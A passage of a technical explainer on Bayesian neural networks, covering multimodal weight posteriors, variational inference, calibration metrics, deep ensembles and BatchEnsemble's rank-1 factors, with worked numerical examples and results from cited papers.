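# Rank-1 Bayesian neural networks and mixture posteriors

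## Uncertainty about a network's weights and how it is measured

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, instead of a fixed value for each. The distribution expresses how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. When plausible weights give different answers, the network's prediction is less confident. Distributions over millions of weights require a lot of computation and memory, and Bayesian networks have often predicted less accurately than ordinary ones. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design that requires less of both resources. A rank-1 Bayesian neural network keeps one fixed copy of the weights and puts distributions only on small vectors, the rank-1 factors, that rescale those weights. The main alternative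 is the deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predicted probabilities are averaged.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A classification network takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible label y. This probability is written p(y | x, w), where w is the set of all the network's weights. Ordinary training searches for one w that gives the training labels high probability. The result is a point estimate, which gives a single value for each weight and no measure of uncertainty about it.

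The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, p(w), which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to all the labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have been seen:

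p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator averages the likelihood over every setting of the weights that the prior allows. Nobody can compute that average for a deep network, so nobody can compute the exact posterior either. Finding one of the posterior's peaks is much easier. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) explains that maximising the posterior under a Gaussian prior amounts to ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

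A Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Each setting of the weights gives a prediction, which counts in proportion to that setting's posterior probability. In practice, one draws several settings, runs the network with each, and averages the resulting probabilities. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as the special case in which one setting has all the probability. They argue that this simplification is most harmful in modern networks, because many different settings fit the data about equally well.

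Sampling methods can draw from something close to the true posterior, but they need a great deal of computation. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) cites an experiment that needed 512 of Google's TPU chips to sample this way for a 20-layer image classifier. Most work therefore uses an approximate posterior, a simpler distribution that stands in for the true one.

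### Why the posterior has many modes

A mode is a region of weight space where the posterior is high, in practice the neighbourhood of one trained solution. Many modes are copies of each other. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the network's outputs nor the usual Gaussian prior, so the posterior is equally high before and after the swap. A layer of d units has d! possible orderings. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) multiplies these factorials across the hidden layers to count the equivalent copies of a mode. Two hidden layers of ten units each allow about 13 trillion copies.

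Rescaling also leaves the output unchanged in networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so rescaling produces a continuous family of equivalent settings, whereas swapping produces separate peaks. Rescaling does change the size of the weights, and therefore their prior density. Laurent and colleagues proved that exactly one rescaling of a network minimises the sum of its squared weights. The small networks they trained with weight decay never reached that minimum, so in practice the prior narrows this family but does not remove it.

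Other modes compute different functions that fit the training data equally well but give different answers elsewhere. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) constructs examples in two-layer networks. The chosen settings of the inner weights all had identical training error, without relying on swaps or rescalings, yet their predictions at a new input fell into several distinct clusters. These examples show that such modes exist, though the networks were small and the weights were deliberately constructed. Laurent and colleagues studied a network of realistic size, comparing pairs drawn from 1,000 separately trained 18-layer image classifiers. The size of the difference in predictions hardly varied from pair to pair, and they concluded that two training runs are extremely unlikely to end in similar functions.

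This distinction affects the averaged prediction. If two equivalent copies each give the correct label a probability of 0.9, their average is also 0.9, so the second copy adds nothing. If two modes compute different functions and give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, which reflects a disagreement that neither prediction shows alone. Wilson and Izmailov point out more generally that weight settings with similar functions are largely redundant in the average. An approximate posterior can therefore ignore nearly all of the 13 trillion copies, provided it covers several modes with different functions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reserves the word "mode" for distinct functions.

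Treating the peaks as isolated is a simplification. Fort and colleagues recount that a straight line between two trained solutions crosses a region where the network fits badly, but that researchers have also found curved paths along which the fit stays good. The network's function changes along these paths even though the training loss stays nearly constant.

### Two peaks in one dimension

A model with a single weight can show the difference between uncertainty between modes and local uncertainty, the spread of plausible weights around one mode. Let the model's output at input x be (1 − x)w² + xw, and let all the training examples lie at x = 0, where the output is w². If the observed values are close to 4, weights near 2 and −2 fit equally well. With a prior that is symmetric about zero, the posterior has two equal peaks. Suppose each peak has a standard deviation of 0.3.

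At x = 1 the output is w, and its variance is 2² + 0.3² = 4.09. The 4 comes from not knowing which peak is right, and the 0.09 comes from local uncertainty. An approximation that covers only one peak has a variance of 0.09, which greatly understates the uncertainty. Two point estimates, at 2 and −2, have a variance of 4 and leave out only the local uncertainty. A mixture posterior, made of one component distribution per peak, can include both. At x = 0, covering the second peak doesn't help, since both peaks predict a value near 4.

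These proportions depend on the chosen numbers. With peaks at 0.3 and −0.3 and the same spread around each, the two parts would be equal. Experiments are needed to determine how much local uncertainty adds in a real network once several modes are covered.

### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for an approximate posterior into an optimisation problem. One picks a family of distributions q(w) with adjustable parameters and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log(q / p), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The true posterior is unknown, but the divergence can be rearranged:

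KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(D)

Here E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The last term does not depend on q, so it is enough to minimise the first two, which make up the variational loss. The first is the expected negative log-likelihood of the training data, which is small when weights drawn from q fit the labels well. The second grows as q moves away from the prior. Many papers use the negative of this loss, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

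Blundell and colleagues made this loss practical for ordinary network training. At each step, their method draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets each weight to μ + σε, where μ and σ are that weight's mean and standard deviation. It then computes the loss and adjusts μ and σ by the usual gradient calculation. When a step uses only B of the N training examples, the method multiplies the data term by N/B so that it isn't too small relative to the prior term.

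Because of the direction of the divergence, the loss heavily penalizes q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only slightly for leaving out a peak. Gelberg and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a target with two equal Gaussian peaks. The fit settled on one peak when the two were more than about five standard deviations apart; when they were closer, it sat halfway between them and was wider than either. In the one-weight example the peaks are about 13 standard deviations apart, so a single Gaussian should settle on one and lose the uncertainty between them. A compromise in the middle would be worse, because a weight of zero predicts 0 where the data are near 4. Gelberg and colleagues argue that such compromises between equivalent copies contribute to the poor fit of variational networks.

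Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved that an approximation that treats the weights as independent, whether Gaussian or not, must settle on one peak of the posterior when the peaks are well separated along at least two weights. For example, a posterior over two weights might have peaks at (−3, −3) and (3, 3). If each weight independently takes values near −3 and near 3, the approximation also gives probability to (−3, 3) and (3, −3), where the posterior is almost zero. The loss penalises this, and the only way to avoid the penalty is to drop one of the peaks. The proof extends to more than two peaks. Better optimisation does not help, because the one-peak solution is the true minimum of the loss.

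### The factorised Gaussian posterior

The most common approximate posterior, called a factorised or mean-field Gaussian, gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. Each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation, so the number of parameters doubles. For the image classifier that Dusenberry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the count rises from 36.5 million to 73 million.

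The factorised Gaussian network was also less accurate than the ordinary network, despite being larger. After what Dusenberry and colleagues describe as an extensive search over settings, it reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.0% for the ordinary network, and 77.3% against 79.8% on the harder CIFAR-100. This is underfitting, meaning that the network learns less from the training data than an ordinary network of the same shape. They suspected two causes, the noise that random weights add to training and the combined pull of a prior on every weight.

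The size of that pull can be worked out. For a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) gives the prior term in closed form as a sum over weights, in which each weight contributes

½ [λ(μ² + σ²) − log(λσ²) − 1]

A weight adds nothing to the KL term when its distribution equals the prior. If its mean stays at zero and its standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of the prior's, it adds about 1.8, or roughly 66 million across 36.5 million weights. The data term is much smaller. A network that gave equal probability to all ten classes on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have a total negative log-likelihood of about 115,000. Narrowing every weight's distribution this much would therefore increase the KL term by more than it could reduce the data term. The loss is lower if most weights stay close to the prior, where they act as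 noise.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, call this effect prior dominance and analyse it exactly for linear networks with one hidden layer. Once the layer is wide enough, every mean in the best factorised Gaussian is zero and the predictions do not depend on the data. A common remedy is to multiply the prior term by a factor T smaller than 1. They show that the average prediction can match that of the exact posterior if T shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Matching the variance requires T to shrink in proportion to one over the width, and no single schedule of this form achieves both.

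These results concern a limit in a simplified model, and the CIFAR networks above lost a few points of accuracy without collapsing. Zhang and Randrianarisoa also point to work from 2024 that successfully applied Gaussian variational learning to large modern networks. Still, the theory gives a reason to want fewer random quantities per network, which is the reasoning behind placing distributions on small vectors.

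### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy counts correct answers and ignores the probabilities attached to them. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes them into account: it is the average, over test inputs, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Lower is better. Some papers print it as a sum, but the average allows comparison between test sets of different sizes. For three test inputs:

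- probability 0.9 for the correct label: −log 0.9 = 0.105
- probability 0.6 for the correct label: −log 0.6 = 0.511
- probability 0.1 for the correct label: −log 0.1 = 2.303

The NLL is the average of the three, 0.973. Confident mistakes dominate the score, so most of it comes from the last input. If the probability of that input's correct label had been 0.01, the NLL would have risen to 1.74.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that if a network makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To compute the ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.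 If only 70 of those 100 predictions were correct, their bin would have a gap of 0.1.

A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that always gave each class a probability of 0.1 would have an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%. Test error and NLL can also move in opposite directions during training. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse, meaning its probabilities became less trustworthy.

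Two further measures compare the members of an ensemble, the networks whose predictions are averaged. Disagreement is the share of test inputs on which two members predict different classes. Less accurate networks can disagree on more inputs, so Fort and colleagues divide disagreement by the error rate. Their formula for unrelated predictions gives a disagreement of about 19% for two networks with 90% accuracy on a ten-class problem, and about 50% for two with 70% accuracy.

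Disagreement registers only the top class, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the full probabilities. It is the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the mean prediction of all members, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose that two members split their probability 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.9 between two classes. The divergence is 0.37. If they split it 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6, they still disagree about the class, but the divergence is only 0.02. (The formula in Fort and colleagues is a sum over members without the division by their number, so their values may not be on the same scale as those in other papers.)

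Out-of-distribution detection measures how well a model's uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A typical test checks whether a network trained on CIFAR-10 is less certain about photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than about CIFAR-10 images. Laurent and colleagues report two scores for this. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises performance over all thresholds, and higher is better. The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of one group caught by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the other. Separation is rarely perfect, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a network trained on handwritten digits that had very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing.

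### The datasets

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in 10 classes, with 50,000 images for training. CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of training images over 100 classes, so it has 500 per class and is considerably harder. ImageNet has about a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are versions of the test sets corrupted with noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage at five levels of severity. The training images stay clean. The number of corruption types varies between papers. For CIFAR-10-C, Fort and colleagues list 19 and Dusenberry and colleagues average over 15, so their scores are not directly comparable.

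MIMIC-III is a database of de-identified hospital records, on which Dusenberry and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a patient would die.

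## Deep ensembles, several networks trained separately

A deep ensemble covers several posterior modes with ordinary training and no variational inference. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a non-Bayesian way to estimate a network's uncertainty. It has since become the usual baseline for Bayesian networks.

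### The procedure

The training loss must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities. The negative log-likelihood qualifies, so an ordinary classifier needs no change. A network that predicts a number needs a second output to give the variance as well as the mean.

One then draws K random sets of starting weights and trains one network from each. Each network trains on all the training data, in its own random order. The networks exchange no information, so they can train in parallel. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the K predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members. They also describe an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples with small changes that raise the loss, but Fort and colleagues omit this step.

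Many older ensemble methods give each member a random resample of the training data. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Random starting weights and random data order were enough to make the members differ. When Fort and colleagues varied the two separately, the starting weights had the larger effect.

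On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured how the scores change as the ensemble grows:

| Members | Error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

The second member brings more than half of the total improvement in NLL, and the first five bring 88% of it. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño and found that skill levelled off at about 10 to 20 members. But computation, memory and storage keep growing in proportion to the number of networks, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

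### A mixture of point masses

Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write the ensemble as an approximate posterior:

q(w) = (1/K) [δ(w − w₁) + … + δ(w − w_K)]

Here w_k stands for the trained weights of member k, and δ(w − w_k) is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on that one setting. If q replaces the posterior in the Bayesian prediction, the integral becomes an average of K terms, which is the ensemble's prediction. A deep ensemble is therefore a mixture posterior whose components have equal weights and no width. Later methods replace each point mass with a distribution around that member's weights.

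The variational loss can't be used to choose between ensembles. A point mass has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so every ensemble gets the same infinite loss.

### Why averaging lowers the loss

The function −log is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Its value at the average of several points is therefore never higher than the average of its values at those points, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. If member k gives the correct label a probability of p_k, then

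−log[(p₁ + … + p_K) / K] ≤ (1/K) [−log p₁ − … − log p_K]

The left side is the ensemble's loss and the right side is the average loss of its members. The inequality holds for every input, so it also holds for the NLL on any test set, clean or corrupted. For example, if two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The ensemble gives the label a probability of 0.6, so its loss is 0.511.

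The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ensemble's score is lower than the members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. With two classes, the members above score 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.50, and the ensemble scores 0.32. The difference of 0.18 is the sum of the variances, which are 0.09 for each class.

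The guarantee only compares the ensemble with its average member, and in this example the first member alone does better than the ensemble. According to McAfee and Barnes, though, ensembles in practice tend to beat each of their members on new data.

Averaging the members' predictions is not guaranteed to improve accuracy or expected calibration error (ECE). For example, suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.1 to the correct class in a two-class problem. Two of them classify the input correctly, but the average probability is 0.37, so the ensemble picks the wrong class. Averaging also tends to lower confidence, which helps when the members are overconfident but can harm calibration when they are not.

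### Separate runs compared with samples around one solution

Averaging helps an ensemble more when its members differ more. Fort and colleagues tested whether networks from separate training runs differ more than networks with weights sampled around a single solution. On CIFAR-10, they trained two small convolutional networks, which reached test accuracies of 64% and 71%, and a 20-layer residual network, which reached 90%. They repeated parts of the experiment on CIFAR-100 and, with a 50-layer network, on ImageNet.

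They used four ways of sampling around a trained network:

- moving its weights some distance in a random direction
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units
- a Gaussian with an independent mean and standard deviation for each weight, calculated from the last part of the training run
- a low-rank Gaussian, which varies the weights along the few directions in which they had recently moved the most

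The weights of two separate runs had a cosine similarity near zero. Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so comparing their predictions is more informative. Snapshots from a single run gave similar predictions, while the final networks of different runs disagreed on many more inputs. On a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the samples drawn around one run stayed close to it and never overlapped with another run.

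Sampling further from the solution produces more disagreement but less accurate networks. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted disagreement, divided by the error rate, against accuracy. Separately trained networks had a better combination of the two than networks from any of the four sampling methods. The advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

They also took five samples from each method and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the samples' predictions on the house numbers in SVHN. It was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the independent Gaussian. The independent Gaussian has the same factorised form as the usual variational posterior, and its samples differed less than a tenth as much as separate runs. But it is only a stand-in for variational inference,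 because its means and standard deviations came from the training path, not from minimising the variational loss.

Finally, Fort and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of variation add up. Using the 71% network, they compared a single solution, an average over ten samples around it, an ensemble, and an ensemble with ten samples around each member. The last did best, although separate runs contributed more than local sampling. They found the same pattern on corrupted images and, for random directions, on ImageNet. The idea that covering several modes and representing local uncertainty bring complementary benefits comes from this work.

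The evidence for the local half of that idea was weaker. The 71% network performed poorly by the standards of CIFAR-10, and Fort and colleagues observed that local sampling helped less when the individual networks had found better solutions. One of their local variants averaged the weights from the last few epochs. This produces a better point estimate with no spread, so an improvement from working within a mode need not come from uncertainty.

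Later experiments support the advantage of separate runs. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued with the data in different orders. They measured diversity by how much averaging reduces the loss. According to their fitted curve, sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the diversity of fully separate runs. Pairs that shared most of their training and then learned only small low-rank corrections to the common weights were two to four times less diverse than pairs that continued training all their weights from the same point.

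*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that take in a table of data and predict the labels of new rows. On tables within the range of sizes used in pretraining, ensembles improved the log probability of the correct labels by 1.7–3.1% over the average member. Variational learning and sampling within a mode also helped, but less.

### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

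Training each network with weight decay brings it close to a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. Wilson and Izmailov therefore interpret the ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian average. They argue that a few points in different modes can approximate this average better than many points in one mode.

A sampling method should come closer to the true posterior with every extra sample. The main objection to deep ensembles is that they do not converge to it even with infinitely many members because, as McAfee and Barnes explain, every member sits at a peak. In the one-weight example, a thousand members would all be at 2 or −2, and the variance at x = 1 could never exceed 4. The ensemble can also have the wrong proportion of members at each peak, because the share of runs that end there depends on how many starting points lead to it, which need not match the posterior probability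 around it.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, similarly argue that visiting many modes does not guarantee samples from the posterior. Methods that do sample from the posterior add a specific amount of random noise to each training step, and deep ensembles omit this noise.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe deep ensembles and Bayesian inference as searches for a distribution q over weights, but with different losses. The Bayesian posterior is the only distribution that minimises the full variational loss. An ensemble minimises only the data term of that loss, which is the average training loss under q. If two settings of the weights fit equally well, any division of probability between them gives the same average loss, so infinitely many distributions minimise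 it.

In the one-weight example, giving equal probability to 2 and −2 fits the training data as well as giving 99% to 2 and 1% to −2, and the ensemble's training loss does not favour either choice. The variance at x = 1 is 4 with equal probabilities and 0.16 with the 99% and 1% split.

### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that ensembles are Bayesian after all, and that their averaging is exact. Empirical Bayes is the practice of learning the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. One common version chooses the prior that maximises p(D), the denominator in Bayes' theorem. Their argument has three steps:

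1. p(D) is the average likelihood under the prior. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so if any prior is allowed, the best ones put all their probability on the weights with the highest likelihood.
2. All of these weights have the same likelihood, c. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which here is the prior times a constant. The posterior therefore equals the prior.
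3. An ensemble whose members all reach the highest likelihood is one of these priors. It is also its own posterior, so averaging over its members is exact Bayesian averaging.

The mathematics is correct, and it doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who assume a fixed prior. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the data are used to select the prior rather than to update one chosen beforehand, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. Applying Bayes' theorem then leaves the prior unchanged. The uncertainty in the final prediction comes entirely from which points are in the prior, and that depends on the random starts of the training runs.

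The same argument applies to a single network. One point mass on a best-fitting setting of the weights maximises p(D) just as well as five do, and it too equals its own posterior. By this argument, an ordinary network would perform exact Bayesian averaging with no uncertainty about its weights. In the one-weight example, the argument justifies a variance of 4, 0.16 or zero equally well, so it cannot explain why five networks measure uncertainty better than one.

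Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that such priors could be said to "trivialize Bayesian inference", that infinitely many of them are optimal, and that their result gives no way to tell which would produce the best uncertainty estimates.

Exactness also requires every member to reach the same maximum likelihood, and small differences in average loss produce large differences in likelihood. Suppose two members have average training losses of 0.0100 and 0.0101 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their total losses differ by 5, so their likelihoods differ by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Starting from equal prior weights, Bayes' theorem would give more than 99% of the posterior to the better member, while the ensemble gives each member half.

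A follow-up, *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (2025), treats the point-mass prior as too strong. It still learns the prior from the data, but only for the last layer, and makes it wide enough to leave some uncertainty around the best-fitting weights.

### Larger single networks

An ensemble of five has five times as many weights as one member, so a fair test should also include a larger single network. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, 0.084, and both scored 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so widening the network and averaging several networks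 mostly helped on the same images.

They then tested whether ensembles are more robust than single networks when the test images change. They used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, and trained their own ensembles. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one. Ensembles followed the same trend line, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%, and showed no extra robustness in NLL or Brier score. An ensemble does better than its members on shifted images, but no better than a single network that matches it on the original ones. The same was true of BatchEnsemble, a relative of the deep ensemble that uses fewer resources and shares most of its weights among members.

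Abe and colleagues also questioned using disagreement between members to detect unfamiliar inputs. Members vary more on shifted images, but each member is also less certain about them. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance between members was almost the same for familiar and shifted images. In a case where they could compute the exact posterior, its variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even when average uncertainty was equal. They conclude that ensemble members should not count as true posterior samples, though they take no position on whether ensembles approximate the Bayesian average.

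The comparison shows that a larger network can reach the same scores without ensembling, but it doesn't refute the results of Fort and colleagues. An ensemble still beats its average member because its members differ, and separate runs still differ more than samples around one solution. Abe and colleagues recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network, partly because training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

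They matched the two options on performance, not on computing resources or data. In more recent experiments with language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three models with single models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training computation. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the single model, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. In their character-level models, the part of the loss that averaging removes falls by about 17% when size increases tenfold, while the avoidable loss that remains after averaging falls by about 32%. If these trends continue, ensembles will eventually have a lower loss than larger single models, but how soon depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach.

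Ensembles beat single models when training data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) but let them pass over this text many times. They tuned the weight decay carefully and estimated that a single model's loss would fall no lower than 3.43, however large the model. For ensembles of models with 300 million parameters each, the corresponding limit was 3.34, and three members were enough to beat 3.43. The researchers combined the members' predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result, which also never gives a higher loss than the members' average. The limit fell to 3.27 when each member made more passes over the data with less weight decay. These settings made a single model worse, but averaging partly cancelled the members' individual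 errors. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a large enough ensemble has a lower loss than every single model within a certain range of sizes.

Kim and colleagues also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and did better than the 3.43 limit for single models trained directly on the text. A single network the size of one member can therefore achieve most of an ensemble's improvement, although in this case it required training the eight networks first.

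## BatchEnsemble, several networks sharing one set of weights

A deep ensemble of K members stores K complete networks. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) stores one network and gives each member two small vectors per layer that rescale the shared weights. The ensemble is still a mixture of point masses, but every point is a rescaling of the same weights. Rank-1 Bayesian neural networks put distributions on these vectors.

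### The rank-1 factors

Let W be the shared weight matrix of a layer, with one row per output and one column per input. Member k has a vector r_k with one entry per output and a vector s_k with one entry per input. Its own weight matrix is

W_k = W ∘ (r_k s_kᵀ)

The symbol ∘ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The outer product r_k s_kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is entry i of r_k times entry j of s_k. All of its rows are multiples of one another, so it has rank 1, and r_k and s_k are called rank-1 factors. (Wen and colleagues use the letters the other way round, with r for inputs and s for outputs.)

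The network never has to compute W_k. For an input x, output i of the layer is a sum over the inputs j, before any bias or nonlinearity. Every term contains the same r_i, which can therefore move outside the sum (the member's index k is left out here):

Σ_j W_ij r_i s_j x_j = r_i Σ_j W_ij (s_j x_j)

Written for all outputs at once, this is

W_k x = r_k ∘ (W (s_k ∘ x))

A member can therefore multiply the layer's inputs elementwise by s_k, apply the shared matrix, and multiply the outputs elementwise by r_k. For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with r = (2, −1), s = (1, 3) and x = (5, 1). Multiplying x by s gives (5, 3), applying W gives (11, 27), and multiplying by r gives (22, −27).

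- With the member's own matrix: the outer product has rows (2, 6) and (−1, −3), so W_k has rows (2, 12) and (−3, −12). Applied to x, it gives 2·5 + 12·1 = 22 and −3·5 − 12·1 = −27.
- With the shared matrix: the scaled inputs are (5, 3). W turns them into 1·5 + 2·3 = 11 and 3·5 + 4·3 = 27. Multiplying by r gives 22 and −27 again.

### Running all members in one batch

Graphics processors work on many examples at once, stored as the rows of a matrix X. Since every member uses the same W, rows that belong to different members can go through a single matrix multiplication:

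Y = ((X ∘ S) Wᵀ) ∘ R

The rows of S and R are the vectors s_k and r_k of the member that handles each row. To make a prediction, one copies the test batch K times, gives one copy to each member, and averages the resulting probabilities.

Wen and colleagues split each training batch of 128 images into four groups of 32, one for each member. Each member trains on only a quarter of the images in each pass over the data, so they trained the ensemble for 375 passes, compared with 250 for a single network.

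Sharing W always saves memory, but the saving in time depends on the hardware. Four copies of a batch still need four times as many multiplications, which add little time only if the processor has spare capacity. Wen and colleagues report that four members made predictions three times faster than a deep ensemble of four. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) trained every member on every image, which took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for a deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

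### Counting the parameters

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 weights, not counting biases. Each member adds 1,000 entries in r and 1,000 in s, so four members need 1,000,000 + 4 × 2,000 = 1,008,000 numbers, compared with 4,000,000 for four separate layers.

A layer with m outputs and n inputs needs mn + K(m + n) numbers for K members. The relative increase is larger in small layers. In a 10-by-10 layer, each member adds 20 numbers to the 100 shared weights. Wen and colleagues report that a 32-layer image classifier with four members has 10% more parameters than a single network. In the 18-layer classifier used by Zamyatin and colleagues, the parameter count rose from 11.17 million to 11.22 million, compared with 44.71 million for a deep ensemble.

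### Random signs as starting values

Wen and colleagues set each starting entry of r_k and s_k to +1 or −1 at random. If all the factors started at 1, every member would start as the same network. With random signs, every entry of the outer product is also +1 or −1, so any two members start with weights of the same size, about half of them with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between their weight matrices is therefore close to zero in a large layer, as it is for networks initialized separately at random.

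The starts are not fully independent, since r and s together contain far fewer random values than W has entries. Wen and colleagues call them pseudo-independent. They considered adding a loss term that rewards differences between members, but found that random signs made the members diverse enough without it. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tried mutually orthogonal vectors, which did no better than random signs.

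Changing a factor's sign also affects the network differently from changing its size. With rectified linear units, raising r_i from 1 to 2 only rescales the unit's output (ignoring biases), and the next layer's s can cancel this exactly, as in the rescaling symmetry described earlier. If r_i goes from 1 to −1, the unit becomes active for inputs on which it used to output zero, and no later scaling can undo that. Random signs therefore give members different functions from the start, while positive factors near 1 leave them much more alike.

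### Accuracy and diversity in the original experiments

Wen and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble with four members on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a 32-layer residual network with four times the usual number of filters. They compared it with a single network, a deep ensemble of four networks, and a network that averages several predictions made with dropout switched on.

| | One network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
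|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 95.31% | 95.72% | 95.94% | 96.30% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 78.32% | 78.89% | 80.32% | 81.02% |
| CIFAR-10 ECE | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 ECE | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.068 |

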